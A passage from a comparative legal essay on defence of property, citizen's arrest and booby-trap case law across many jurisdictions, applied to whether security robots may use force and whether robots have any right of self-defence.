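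Canada has one flexible test, set out in section 35 of Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985). The section protects someone who reasonably believes that they are in peaceable possession of property and that another person is about to take, is taking or has just taken it. The defender must be trying to stop the taking or get the property back, and the act must be reasonable in the circumstances. It also protects people acting under the possessor's authority, such as guards. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Reforms to Self-Defence and Defence of Property*, the courts have clearly held that deadly force to protect property alone is unreasonable. In its guide *Using reasonable force to defend myself or my property*, the Canadian law firm Kruse Law considers it reasonable to grab a burglar and knock them down but not to shoot them.

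England similarly allows reasonable force to prevent a crime, and Japan and China apply their general self-defense rules to property. India's law is closer to Texas's. It lists property crimes that can justify killing, including robbery and breaking into a house at night, provided the defender does no more harm than necessary.

### The home

A break-in matters legally mostly because it endangers the people inside. According to the Canadian guide, a threat to a dwelling usually creates enough personal danger for the rules on defending people to apply, and those rules do allow deadly force.

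In US states that impose a duty to retreat, the castle doctrine removes it at home. Many states also add a legal presumption, which a court must treat as true unless the other side disproves it or the facts behind it. Texas law presumes that a resident reasonably believed deadly force was necessary if they had reason to believe that someone was forcing their way into the occupied home. This presumption applies only if the resident did not provoke the intruder and was not committing a crime more serious than a minor traffic offense. Florida has a similar presumption, with exceptions that include police officers entering on duty.

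New York has no such presumption, but it allows residents to use deadly force when they reasonably believe it is necessary to stop a burglary of a dwelling. The large difference between Florida's and New York's rules for the street is therefore much smaller inside a home. Colorado forbids deadly force merely to stop theft, but allows it against an intruder in a dwelling if the occupant reasonably believes that the intruder has committed or intends another crime there and might use any physical force, "no matter how slight".

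Supporters of these rules argue that a resident woken at night cannot safely find out what an intruder wants. The main objection is that residents also shoot people who aren't intruders. In 1992 Yoshihiro Hattori, a 16-year-old Japanese exchange student looking for a Halloween party, went to the wrong house in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and the owner, Rodney Peairs, shot him dead. A jury acquitted Peairs, but a civil court later ordered him to pay Hattori's parents about $650,000. Broader rules also don't seem to deter burglars. The economists Cheng Cheng and Mark Hoekstra found in 2013 that states that expanded the castle doctrine had about 8 percent more homicides and no fall in burglaries.

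England's householder rule, in force since 2013, applies to people who defend themselves or others against someone they believe to be a trespasser in their dwelling. They automatically lose the defense only if the force was "grossly disproportionate", whereas in other cases disproportionate force is enough to lose it. The rule does not cover force used only to protect property.

The leading case on the rule arose in 2013, when a householder restrained an intruder, Denby Collins, in a headlock and Collins fell into a coma. Prosecutors brought no charges, and Collins's family argued that the rule violated the right to life. In 2016 the High Court rejected the challenge but read the rule narrowly. A jury must first ask whether the force was grossly disproportionate. If it was not, the jury must still decide whether the force was reasonable in the circumstances as the householder believed them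 to be. The case also shows that restraining someone can cause serious injury, even without a weapon or a blow.

Italy's written law goes further. Since 2006, article 52 of its Penal Code has presumed that a resident's force against an intruder is proportionate when the resident is protecting people, or protecting property from an intruder who does not back off and might attack. In 2019 the Italian parliament added that proportionality "always" exists in these cases, and that people always act in legitimate defense when they repel an intrusion involving violence or a threat to use weapons or other physical coercion. Another change, to article 55, exempts residents from punishment if they go too far in protecting someone's safety while in "grave disturbance" caused by the danger. Italian courts still require a present danger and necessary force, so these changes do not allow a resident to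 shoot a burglar who is running away.

Japan has had a special law on burglary and robbery since 1930. It treats killing or injuring a criminal as self-defense if the defender was removing a present danger to someone's life, body or chastity while, for example, preventing a theft or expelling an intruder. If there was no such danger but the defender acted out of fear, surprise or agitation, the law waives punishment. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that the force must still be an appropriate response, but that this test is looser than the one for ordinary self-defense.

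French law presumes that a person acted in self-defense if they repelled a night-time break-in at an inhabited place or resisted theft or looting carried out with violence. Prosecutors can rebut the presumption in both cases. Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à reconnaître une présomption de légitime défense* (2026), a bill that the French lower house sent to the upper house in July 2026, would create a presumption for police officers, not householders.

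Germany has no special rule for homes, but its general rules can protect a resident who kills someone after misjudging a threat. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice acquitted a member of the Hells Angels who had shot a police officer dead through his front door. Officers were breaking in at dawn without identifying themselves, and he thought rival bikers had come to kill him.

### Canada's home-invasion debate

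Canada has no castle doctrine, and its politicians have been arguing about whether it needs one. In 2025 an Ontario homeowner seriously injured an intruder, and police charged both men, according to LawNow. In January 2026, Conservative Party members voted for a "castle law" policy that would let residents take whatever action they thought necessary, including lethal force.

In March the Conservative MP Sandra Cobena followed with a milder bill, under which courts would presume force against a home invader to be reasonable unless evidence shows otherwise, according to CityNews' *Conservatives introduce bill to create self-defence law for home invasions* (2026). She argued that the present law puts the onus on homeowners and forces them through long, costly trials. Noah Weisbord, a law professor at McGill University, replied that the prosecution must already disprove self-defense beyond reasonable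 doubt, and called the current law "extremely permissive".

Weisbord is right about the burden of proof at trial, but Cobena has a point about what happens before a trial. Her party cited the case of an Ontario man who shot a home invader in 2019 and spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. A presumption might lead prosecutors to drop such cases sooner, although it would not stop the police from arresting people.

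In October 2026 another member's bill, Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-293*, proposed a separate offense of violent home invasion. After a man died in a Toronto home invasion in November, Ontario's government asked for an explicit guarantee that residents need not retreat from their homes, according to Barrie 360's *Ontario seeks Criminal Code changes to protect home invasion victims* (2026). It also wanted a list of factors for judging whether force was reasonable, such as whether children were present and how long the residents had to respond. Toronto police had counted 149 home invasions in 2024, 93 in 2025 and 111 so far in 2026, which is not a steady rise. On December 2 the Conservative MP Leslyn Lewis was still urging the federal government to support her party's bills, according to Palliser Post's *Conservative MP calls for action on home-invasion legislation* (2026).

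### Holding a suspect for the police

Private guards usually have no more power to arrest people than any other private person. German trade law makes this explicit and adds only the rights that a client can pass on, such as the right to exclude people from a building. A guard who grips a suspect's arm therefore normally relies on **citizen's arrest**, the power of private people to hold a suspected criminal for the police.

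In Germany, anyone may hold a person they catch in the act, or chase straight afterwards, if that person might flee or cannot be identified immediately. France allows this for offenses punishable by prison. Japan and China also let private people seize someone caught committing a crime and hand them over to the authorities. In India, a private person must have seen a serious offense and must hand over the suspect within six hours. In England, the person must have reasonable grounds to believe the arrest is necessary, for example to stop the suspect from escaping, and it must be impractical for a police officer to make the arrest instead.

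Canada relaxed its rules on arrests by property owners after a case at a Toronto grocery. In 2009 the owner, David Chen, recognized a man who had stolen plants from him about an hour earlier, and tied him up. The police charged Chen because the law then required him to catch a thief in the act. A court acquitted him, and in 2012 Parliament allowed owners and people they authorize to make an arrest within a reasonable time after the offense if the police cannot feasibly do it. The timing rule could matter for a security robot that recognizes a returning thief from its recordings, because in many places a guard could not lawfully seize the man on that basis alone.

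A mistake about the crime can make a citizen's arrest unlawful. In the English case of *Self* (1992), a store detective and a bystander tried to arrest a man they suspected of stealing a chocolate bar, and he fought them off. The jury acquitted him of theft. The Court of Appeal then quashed his convictions for assaulting them, because a citizen's arrest for a past offense is lawful only if someone committed that offense. New York also requires that the suspect committed it.

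American shops have more protection. Under the **shopkeeper's privilege**, a merchant can detain someone they reasonably suspect of theft, in a reasonable manner and for a reasonable time, even if the suspect turns out to be innocent. Texas extends this privilege to anyone who reasonably believes another person has stolen property. In 2021 Georgia repealed its general citizen's arrest law after three men chased and killed Ahmaud Arbery, a Black jogger they said they suspected of burglary. The state still lets shop owners and on-duty guards detain suspected thieves.

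Laws that let people detain someone also limit the force they may use. In Texas, a private person must normally make known the purpose of the arrest and the reason for it before using force, and may use deadly force only in the presence and at the direction of a police officer. Many employers tell guards to watch and report suspects instead of touching them, because a rough or mistaken detention can lead to a suit for battery or false imprisonment.

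### Only the laptop is at stake

At 2 a.m., a human owner finds the stranger holding the laptop and sees no threat to anyone. In every system compared here, the owner could probably lawfully grip the stranger's arm to get it back. Under the Model Penal Code, the owner should first tell the stranger to put the laptop down, unless that seems useless or dangerous.

If the stranger pulls free, the owner might punch him or use a weapon. The table assumes that nothing milder would save the laptop.

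| | Punch | Deadly force |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Texas | Lawful | Possibly lawful |
| Florida | Lawful | Possibly lawful, to stop a burglary |
| New York | Lawful | Possibly lawful, to stop a burglary |
| Germany | Lawful | Doubtful |
| France | Doubtful | Almost certainly unlawful |
| England and Wales | Probably lawful | Almost certainly unlawful |
| Canada | Probably lawful | Unlawful |
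| Italy | Probably lawful | Unlawful without a danger of attack |
| Japan | Probably lawful | Almost certainly unlawful |
| India | Lawful | Possibly lawful, because of the night-time break-in |
| China | Lawful unless clearly excessive and seriously harmful | Probably unlawful |

If the stranger drops the laptop and turns to leave, the owner can no longer justify holding the stranger as a way to save the laptop. Burglary is serious enough that the owner could usually make a citizen's arrest instead, but the owner would have to call the police promptly and use no more force than the arrest required. An owner who held on only to punish the burglar would have no defense in any of these systems.

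## What does the law say about devices that use force on their own?

Cases about traps are the closest existing law for a robot that uses force while its owner is out. Courts have judged owners who set traps for two centuries, mostly over the **spring gun**, a loaded gun rigged to fire when someone opens a door or trips a wire. Unlike a person who decides on the spot to grip a burglar's arm, these owners decide to use force days or weeks earlier, without knowing who will walk into the trap. In *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, Meyerowitz (2019) revisited the most famous of these cases because of the parallel with robots.

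### The Brineys' shotgun

In 1957 Bertha Briney inherited an Iowa farmhouse that nobody lived in afterwards. Over the next ten years, intruders broke its windows and took household goods. She and her husband Edward boarded up the house and posted "no trespass" signs, and Edward said he had complained many times to the sheriffs of two counties. On June 11, 1967, three days after another break-in, they tied a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed at stomach height, then lowered the barrel toward the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Nobody could see the gun from outside, and no sign mentioned it.

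Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a gas station attendant, broke in with a friend to look for more of the old bottles and fruit jars they had taken on an earlier visit. When Katko opened the bedroom door, the shot tore away much of his lower leg, including part of the shinbone. He spent 40 days in hospital and about a year in a cast, and the leg healed shorter. He pleaded guilty to a minor theft, paid a $50 fine, and then sued the Brineys. A local jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The Brineys sold 80 of their 120 acres to pay.

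In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa ruled against the Brineys, who had set a spring gun in an empty house. The trial judge had told the jurors that owners may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that will kill or seriously injure someone. A spring gun was justified only against someone committing a violent felony or endangering human life, and breaking into an empty house was neither. The Supreme Court approved these instructions, relying on many earlier cases and on the standard textbook principles that human safety is worth more than property and that owners may not do through a machine what they could not do in person. The court also stressed that the case did not concern the defense of a home or family, since the Brineys lived several miles away.

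Justice Larson dissented. Edward Briney had testified that he only meant to scare intruders, and Larson thought the jury should have decided whether that was true. He would have made owners liable only if they meant to kill or seriously injure someone, or if they set up the device negligently. He also objected to awarding punitive damages to a burglar. The majority did not rule on whether such damages were allowed, because the Brineys' lawyers had not raised the issue at trial.

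Larson's point about intent is weak on these facts. Briney could not explain why he had used a live shell and aimed it to hit someone already inside the house, and he admitted hiding the gun so that it would be a surprise. But intent could matter for a milder device, such as an alarm that fires a blank and injures someone in a way its owner did not foresee. Larson thought any stricter policy should come from the legislature, and Iowa's legislature later imposed one. Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (1999) makes it a crime to set, anywhere, a spring gun or trap that is meant for a person to trigger and can cause serious injury, even if the owner does not intend to injure anyone.

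Many Americans sided with the Brineys, partly because a news agency wrongly reported that the shooting happened in their home. Several state legislatures considered "Briney bills". Nebraska passed a law protecting people who defended their families or real estate "by any means necessary", but the state's courts soon struck it down.

### If the owner had been there

The Brineys lost because Edward could not lawfully have shot Katko in person either. A harder case is an intruder whom the owner could lawfully have shot, such as a robber coming up the stairs with a gun. According to a textbook passage quoted in *Katko*, an owner may use a spring gun against anyone the owner could lawfully injure in the same way if present.

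This rule gives owners a license but also stops them from using a machine to do more than they could do by hand. English judges did not always enforce that limit. *Johnson v. Patterson*, a Connecticut decision of 1840, recounts the English case of *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), in which a man gathering nuts in a wood stepped on a wire and set off one of nine or ten hidden spring guns. The court admitted that the landowner had no right to shoot the man in person, but ruled for the landowner because the man had known there were guns in the wood. The decision caused such a protest that Parliament banned most spring guns in 1827.

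A year after the ban, the courts heard a case about a shooting that had happened before it. Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his home. After thieves took more than £20 worth of flowers and roots, he set a spring gun there without a warning notice. In 1825 a 19-year-old named Bird climbed in to fetch an escaped peafowl, and the gun wounded him severely above the knee, according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*. Bird won the case. In *Bird v Holbrook*, Justice Burrough reasoned that Holbrook would have had no right even to arrest Bird if he had been there, and that an owner may not use a device to get around such a limit. American courts, including Connecticut's in *State v. Moore* (1863), adopted the same limit.

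Legal permission for a device to use force on its own is much more doubtful. In 1970 Don Ceballos, who lived alone in San Anselmo, California, found pry marks on his garage door. He mounted a loaded pistol inside and wired it to fire when the door opened several inches. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys aged 15 and 16 came to the house. The older boy forced the lock, and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon. He argued that he could use a device to shoot a burglar because he could have done so in person.

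In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), all the judges of the Supreme Court of California rejected this rule. Their main objection was that it makes guilt depend on luck. If two owners set identical guns, and one gun shoots a murderer while the other shoots a firefighter, only the second owner is guilty under the rule, although both made the same choice with the same knowledge. People who set traps cannot know in advance whether they are obeying such a rule. Traps also endanger blameless people. The cases listed in *Katko* include a Virginia policeman who died opening the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop, and a boy killed by a gun attached to the window of a Missouri chili stand.

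The Californian judges added that an owner who is present may notice that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". They also held that Ceballos would have lost even under his own rule, because nobody but the boys was on the premises and so the burglary threatened no one with death or serious injury. Much the same would be true of most sites that a security robot patrols at night, where there is only property to protect unless someone is working late.

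The objection that liability would depend on who happens to trigger the device is weaker in civil cases. A civil court decides whether a particular injured person should receive money, and it seems reasonable to treat an armed robber differently from a firefighter. The Supreme Court of California limited its ruling to criminal law, and many American authorities on damages still accept the rule that a device may use whatever force its owner could lawfully have used if present.

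### What the statutes require

The Model Penal Code replaces the owner-if-present rule with a test of the device itself. Hawaii enacted section 3.06(5) almost word for word in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Use of force for the protection of property*. Owners can rely on the ordinary justification for protecting property only if their device meets three conditions:

1. Its makers did not design it to cause death or serious bodily injury, and the owner does not know it to create a substantial risk of either.
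2. Using it against entry or trespass is reasonable in the circumstances as the owner believes them to be.
3. People customarily use such a device for this purpose, or the owner takes reasonable care to let probable intruders know about it.

A device must meet all three, so a warning sign cannot justify a spring gun, although it did in 1820. According to the official commentary, Hawaii previously let a device do whatever its owner could have done in person, but the new code forbids deadly devices "under any circumstances". Tennessee has the same conditions in *Tenn. Code Ann. § 39-11-616* (2026).

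The PaintCam, the camera that fires paintballs at trespassers, might not meet the first condition. A paintball can blind an unprotected eye, so an owner who knew this and let the camera fire at faces would probably be using a device known to create a substantial risk of serious injury. A version that reliably aimed at the legs might pass if there were also a sign at the gate.

Texas law is stricter about devices than about human owners. An owner may sometimes shoot a thief at night under section 9.42 of the Texas Penal Code, which allows deadly force to protect one's own property. For devices, section 9.44, *Use of Device to Protect Property* (2025), applies only the sections on ordinary force and on protecting other people's property. A device must not be designed to cause death or serious bodily injury, and the owner must not know that it creates a substantial risk of either. Its use must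 also be reasonable in the circumstances as the owner reasonably believes them to be "when he installs the device". The section does not separately require a warning or customary use, though a hidden device would be harder to call reasonable.

These American provisions define when owners have a defense. England and Canada also make it a crime to set certain traps, even if nobody walks into one. Section 31 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861*, which continues an 1827 ban, applies to anyone who sets a "spring gun, man trap, or other engine" calculated to kill or inflict grievous bodily harm. The person must intend that result or, as courts have read the section, at least recognize the risk of it. Occupiers who knowingly leave someone else's trap in place are also guilty.

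The Court of Appeal considered the meaning of "engine" in *R v Cockburn* (2008). Nigel Cockburn had welded about 20 four-inch nails to a piece of steel and hung it in a shed so that it swung down at anyone who opened the door. An army officer taking part in a lawful search held an arm across his face, and a nail went into his forearm. Cockburn argued that an object moved only by gravity was not an engine. The judges disagreed, and said that even a deep pit with lethal spikes would count as a man trap. They did not overrule *Munks* (1964), in which a man had wired a French window to give his wife a severe electric shock. He escaped conviction under section 31 because his wiring was electrical rather than mechanical. On these precedents, a robot built to strike intruders would be an engine, but one built to electrocute them might not be.

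Section 31 makes an exception for a spring gun or man trap set inside a dwelling between sunset and sunrise to protect the dwelling. The exception applies only to the Section 31 offense, so an owner whose gun shot a firefighter could still face a charge of manslaughter or unlawful wounding.

Canada has no exception for homes. Section 247 of the Criminal Code applies to anyone who sets a "trap, device or other thing" likely to cause death or bodily harm, intending to cause such harm to a person, known or unknown (Department of Justice Canada). The maximum sentence is five years, rising to ten if the trap injures someone and to life if it kills. "Bodily harm" in Canadian law covers any injury that is more than brief or trifling, so the section could cover a device that only broke fingers, even if such a device might be legal under the American rules. Self-defense is also unlikely to help. A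 speaker at a parliamentary hearing explained that people typically set traps before any particular threat exists, so the force is not closely enough connected in time with an attack (openparliament.ca, 2012).

| | Model Penal Code | Texas | England and Wales | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the rule | Limits the owner's defense | Limits the owner's defense | Makes setting the trap a crime | Makes setting the trap a crime |
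| Harm covered | Death or serious injury | Death or serious injury | Death or grievous harm | Death or bodily harm |
| Owner's state of mind | Knowledge of the risk, unless the device is designed to harm | Knowledge of the risk, unless the device is designed to harm | Intent, or awareness of the risk | Intent to harm |
| Warning | Required unless the device is customary | Part of reasonableness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
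| Exception for homes | None | None | Inside a dwelling at night | None |

### Germany and France

German lawyers call the use of traps "anticipated self-defense". On the prevailing view, installing a device before an attack does not rule out self-defense, because the device acts only once the attack has begun. Under the test in BGH (2017), a judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, a burglar who is forcing a door has already begun an attack. The device must still be the mildest means that would reliably end the attack, as the court restated in BGH (2024).

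A trap can seldom meet that condition, because a spring gun fires the same shot even if a shout would have made the intruder flee. German writers therefore generally expect devices to escalate, for instance from a visible warning to a weak shock. The owner bears the risk if the device injures a harmless visitor or uses more force than was needed. German law in effect accepts the license that California rejected, but a device is much easier to justify if it escalates only as far as it must.

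In the best-known German trap case, a pharmacist in Passau set out a liquor bottle filled with poison after burglars broke into his house in 1994. They had eaten and drunk there and left goods stacked as if they meant to come back. He later told the police officers hiding in the house about the bottle, and eventually removed it. In 1997 the Federal Court of Justice held that he was not guilty of attempted murder. He had thought it uncertain that the burglars would return and drink, and in such cases the attempt begins only when a victim comes within reach of the trap. The court was applying the law of attempts, so its decision did not make poison a lawful defense. But someone who merely sets a trap may not be guilty of an attempted killing in Germany, even where section 247 would make setting it a crime in Canada.

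In France, a device that a burglar triggers can satisfy the timing rule in article 122-5, but a deadly one would fail the article's proportionality test if only property was at stake. Time's *Burglars and Booby Traps* describes the case of Lionel Legras, a garage operator whose country cottage burglars had robbed about a dozen times. He put shotgun cartridges inside a transistor radio, locked it in a cupboard and wired it to go off 90 seconds after anyone moved it or switched it on. A notice outside warned of explosive devices. In 1976 two woodcutters broke in, and the radio killed one of them.

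Legras had given a clearer warning than the Brineys, and his trap was harder to set off by accident. Neither fact would meet the requirements of the current article, because the explosion protected only a radio and other household goods from a thief who was threatening nobody. The 90-second delay counts against such a trap, because by then the thief might have been carrying the radio down a public road, where the blast could hit anyone.

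### Fences, fog and dogs

Owners may still use a good deal of force, or something close to it, when they are away. The judges in *Cockburn* contrasted man traps with defensive measures such as spiked fences and broken glass on top of walls. Spikes and glass can cut a climber badly, but people can see them and avoid injury by staying out.

An electrified security fence uses force more actively, so its legality depends on engineering limits. The international standard IEC 60335-2-76 covers the energizer, the unit that sends pulses of current along the wires. It allows no more than one pulse a second, each lasting at most 10 milliseconds. A pulse may deliver up to 5 joules into a 500-ohm test load representing a human body, unless the manufacturer meets an alternative limit on current. The shock hurts and makes a person's muscles contract, but the long gap between pulses leaves time to let go.

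California adopted these limits by statute. Section 835 of its Civil Code lets owners of commercial or industrial property run an electrified security fence outside residential zones if it meets the 2006 edition of the standard. The fence may be at most 10 feet high. Signs at every gate and at least every 30 feet must be legible from both sides and warn, in words or symbols, of electric shock and the risk to people with pacemakers. An engineer can measure the shock before anyone touches the fence, so a judge does not have to guess whether it is too strong. These statutes set no comparable limit on how hard a machine may grip a burglar.

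Security fog hinders a thief without using physical force. When an alarm goes off, a machine fills the room with thick vapor so that the thief cannot see what to steal. The European standard, EN 50131-8, sets tests for how well such systems obscure vision and gives guidance on installing and maintaining them. Fog can still cause harm indirectly, because a person who can't see, possibly a resident, may fall down a staircase or fail to find the exit. A robot that blocks a doorway creates a similar danger without striking anyone.

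Guard dogs are more like robots than fences are, because they move, respond to what people do and sometimes attack the wrong person. Britain's Guard Dogs Act 1975 forbids using a guard dog at premises unless a capable handler is there and has the dog under control at all times, or the dog is secured so that it cannot roam freely. A notice at each entrance must warn that a guard dog is present. Breaking these rules is an offense. The act does not cover homes or farmland, so its rules apply to a guard dog at a warehouse but not to one in a family's garden.

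Civil claims for injuries by animals in England come under the Animals Act 1971. Keepers of a dangerous animal can be strictly liable, so the victim need not prove carelessness. But section 5(3) protects the keeper against a trespasser if the animal was not there to guard people or property, or if keeping it there for that purpose was "not unreasonable". In *Cummings v Granger* (1976), an untrained Alsatian roaming a London scrapyard at night badly bit a woman who had walked in. The Court of Appeal ruled for the owner because the yard needed protection, there was a large warning sign, and the woman knew about the dog. The bite happened before the Guard Dogs Act 1975, and Lord Denning noted that letting a dog loose without a handler might count as unreasonable in future.

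Courts and legislatures tolerate unattended devices mainly when serious injury is unlikely and people get a warning. Under the Model Penal Code, customary use can replace the warning, as with barbed wire, because people already know what the device does. Robots that grab people are not in customary use, so an owner would need to put up a sign or have the robot give a spoken warning first. Only the rules on dogs require a person in control, apparently because a dog's behavior, unlike a fence's, is hard to predict from a specification.

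### How far a robot resembles a trap

A robot left on guard has the same basic problem as a spring gun. The owner decides what the device may do before knowing who will come, and that person may be a firefighter, a police officer or a teenager at the wrong address. If the robot's software has a fixed response to anyone who enters after midnight, the robot is legally little better than a spring gun. The statutes also judge much of the owner's conduct as it stood before anyone entered. In Texas, the owner's reasonable beliefs when installing the device are decisive, so it is unclear what happens when a software update later gives the robot a stronger grip or a new way to use it.

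Other robots could differ from a trap in ways that matter to the courts' reasoning. Unlike a shotgun set as a trap, they could look at the intruder, speak, wait for an answer, call their owner, begin with a light touch and let go when the person stops resisting. If they reliably recognized firefighters and children, the result would depend much less on luck, the central objection in *Ceballos*. They could also follow the German sequence from warning to mild force better than any fixed device.

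However, the robot must actually have those abilities. Stewart's warning that home robots may be unable to tell a child from an adult suggests that they still largely lack the discretion the Californian judges found missing. An owner who relied on a robot's discretion would need evidence of how often it makes mistakes in the dark and with people who are shouting or half hidden. A robot that misidentifies one visitor in a hundred would still be unsafe to arm, even though it is far more selective than a spring gun.

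Even perfect recognition would not satisfy every statute. Under the Model Penal Code's device clause, the defense fails if the owner knows that a robot guarding property creates a substantial risk of serious injury, even when the robot correctly identifies a burglar. A soft robot with a weak grip is more likely to meet the clause's requirements. It is not designed to injure people, and a low limit on its force could keep the risk of serious harm small, although a staircase or a frail intruder could raise that risk. The clause covers only devices that protect property, so it does not settle what a robot may do to defend a resident under attack.

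Adding a remote operator weakens the comparison between a robot and a trap more than improving its software does. When a person watches the scene and directs each movement, the robot is closer to a tool in that person's hand, and the ordinary rules on human force become easier to apply. The drones that pilots fly at school attackers work this way. NEO can switch between its own software and a human operator, so the same arm might count as a device at one moment and a tool at the next. A workable arrangement for commercial sites, modelled on the Guard Dogs Act, would let a security robot move freely only while a capable person was supervising it. A distant operator with a slow connection and several other robots to watch would be a poor substitute for a handler on site.

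Devices that hold a person without injuring them raise a separate difficulty. After the ban of 1827, English landowners turned to "humane" man traps, which had no teeth and were meant to hold a poacher unharmed until someone came with the key, according to North Herts Museum's *Man Traps and Spring Guns at Burymead*. A robot that grips a burglar's wrist until the police arrive serves the same purpose. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes, an owner may confine someone to protect property only if the owner takes all reasonable measures to release them once it is safe to do so, unless the person is under arrest on a criminal charge. An owner asleep in another city could meet this condition only if the robot alerted them or released the person on its own. The robot would also have to let go if the house caught fire.

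## Does a robot have a right to defend itself or anyone else?

Under the rules on traps, courts judge only the person who set the device. A robot, like a shotgun set as a trap, has no justification of its own for using force, even though it looks more like a defender because it can watch an intruder and choose when to act.

People need a justification for force because using it would otherwise be a crime. Under present law a robot cannot commit an assault, so it has nothing to justify. Self-defense statutes are written for people. Article 15 of the Swiss Penal Code, which Staffler (2023) set out in a lecture at the University of Zurich, gives the right to repel an attack to the person attacked and to anyone else. Many legal systems also require the defender to have a certain state of mind. Under German law, defenders must know of the attack and, on the prevailing view, intend to repel it,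 as Kunovic, Wache and Degen note in a course outline for the University of Freiburg. The law does not yet treat a robot's calculation that an attack is 90 percent likely as a belief.

Robots could hold rights if the law made them legal persons, as it does companies. The American law professor Michael Froomkin thinks this is a remote prospect. As far as he knows, every country treats all robots as chattels, meaning movable property (*On Robot & AI Personhood*, 2022). The one possible exception is Saudi Arabia, which gave "citizenship" to a humanoid robot called Sophia in 2017, and he dismisses that as a publicity stunt. Companies are legal persons because the fiction is useful, but Froomkin sees no similar use for robot personhood, since a company can own the robot.

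When a robot uses force, a court has to identify a person responsible for it and ask whether that person had a justification.

### Who protects whom

Zhu and colleagues describe any defensive act by its threat, its protector and the party protected. A woman fending off a mugger is a (human, human, self) case. If she defends her friend from the mugger instead, the case is (human, human, other). Their analysis covers (robot, human, self), in which a person defends themselves against a robot. They leave robots as protectors to later work, and expect the justification for those cases to be much narrower.

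With a human threat and a robot in the protector's place, the scheme gives four cases.

| Case | Example | What a person might claim |
|---|---|---|
| (human, robot, self) | The robot pushes away a vandal | Defense of the owner's property |
| (human, robot, owner) | The robot blocks a stranger who raises a fist at the owner | The owner's self-defense |
| (human, robot, stranger) | The robot pulls an attacker off a passerby | Defense of others, by whoever directed the robot |
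| (human, robot, property) | The robot grips a thief who is carrying a laptop | Defense of the owner's property |

The scheme sorts the facts well, but it can mislead about the law, because only a person can make the claims in the last column, whatever is in the middle position.

### A robot under attack

A robot has no intrinsic right to preserve itself, as Zhu and colleagues point out. If students kick a delivery robot, the owner could push them away under the ordinary rules on defending property. If the robot pushes them, the owner must rely on the same rules and, in many US states, also meet the conditions for using devices to protect property, such as a low risk of serious injury.

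Necessity is also harder to show for a robot than for a human owner who is present. The robot can often roll away, sound an alarm and film the vandals, and the owner can then sue them for the damage. A lawsuit may be a poor remedy for the owner of a wrecked NEO, but using force would risk injuring a person to save a machine.

Some people think robots deserve more than this. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) studied how people react to robot abuse, and its participants disagreed most sharply about an animal-like Unitree robot. One thought that either the robot should be able to defend itself or its abusers should face criminal action. Others found the idea of rights for a machine ridiculous. For a six-legged spider robot, participants mostly debated property law.

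Of the two remedies that participant proposed, Froomkin considers a ban on abusing lifelike robots more plausible than personhood, because cruelty to them offends people and might carry over to animals and other humans. He thinks evidence that it does carry over would be a strong reason for a ban. But a ban would not entitle the robot to hit back, just as laws against cruelty protect dogs without giving them a right to bite.

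Designers could still build in a right that the law doesn't recognize. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study that uses science fiction to improve robots' behavior, includes a rule against initiating violence toward humans "unless in immediate self-defense". An automatic amendment, meant to close a loophole for harming people, barred self-defense that poses any risk of harm to a human.

An attack on a robot can also endanger a person. If a robot is standing between a stranger and a resident, the stranger could smash it to reach the resident. Force the robot uses to defend itself would then also protect the resident, so the more generous rules on defending people may apply.

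### The robot as a tool

The simplest way to justify force that protects a person is to treat the robot as a tool. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (2024), the German criminal law scholar Tatjana Hörnle writes that someone who deliberately uses a robot to commit a crime is liable for the result, whether the tool is a gun or a machine with some intelligence. The same reasoning should also work in an owner's favor, so a robot's grip that stops an assault should count as the owner's act, just as it would if the grip were the assault.

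The belief that matters is then the one the person directing the robot holds when giving the order. An owner who sees the raised fist and tells the robot to grab the stranger's arm is in much the same position as one who grabs it by hand. If a remote operator is steering the robot, the operator's belief counts, and the operator is defending someone else. The belief may rest partly on what the robot reports. If the robot tells an owner that the stranger has a knife, the owner might reasonably believe it, unless the robot has often been wrong about weapons or similar threats.

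This account is hard to apply when the owner is asleep, because nobody then has any belief about the particular stranger. The closest substitute is the owner's belief, when switching on a guard mode the evening before, that someone might break in and attack. American self-defense statutes generally require the defender to have believed that force was needed at once, and a general worry about burglars does not meet that test. German law is more accommodating because it accepts defenses that owners prepare in advance. Here the owner knew that the device would act against an attack and wanted it to. Trentmann (2018), in *Digital antizipierte Notwehr*, discussed this problem using the example of a computer-controlled spring gun.

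In the Colombian article *Legítima defensa en la era tecnológica*, Vaca Espinosa (2025) imagines a base commander, Germán, who sets up an automated drone to shoot down attacking drones. The drone fires on a hobbyist's harmless drone, and a bullet hits the hobbyist in the shoulder. Vaca Espinosa treats this as Germán's mistake about whether he was under attack. Under Colombian law, Germán could be guilty of negligent injury if the mistake was avoidable, but he would not be guilty of any crime if it was unavoidable.

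The result seems sensible, but it relies on the fiction that Germán had a belief about Carlos's drone. He had none, and may not have known the drone was there. A court could really only examine how carefully he had set up his own drone. Vaca Espinosa ends up close to this position. Following the criminal law scholar Miguel Ontiveros, he would treat defensive devices as a "permitted risk", like road traffic, provided their users fulfil a list of duties. For the drone, these could include expert calibration, tests before installation and regular maintenance. Ontiveros would require a guard dog to have professional training and an assessment of how aggressively it responds.

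Treating a guard robot's use of force as a permitted risk would remove the need to attribute a belief to someone who was asleep at the time. The comparison with traffic is imperfect, however, because drivers injure people as a side effect of getting somewhere, whereas a guard robot grips people on purpose. A society can accept some accidental injuries on the road without accepting that robots will seize the wrong person a few times a year.

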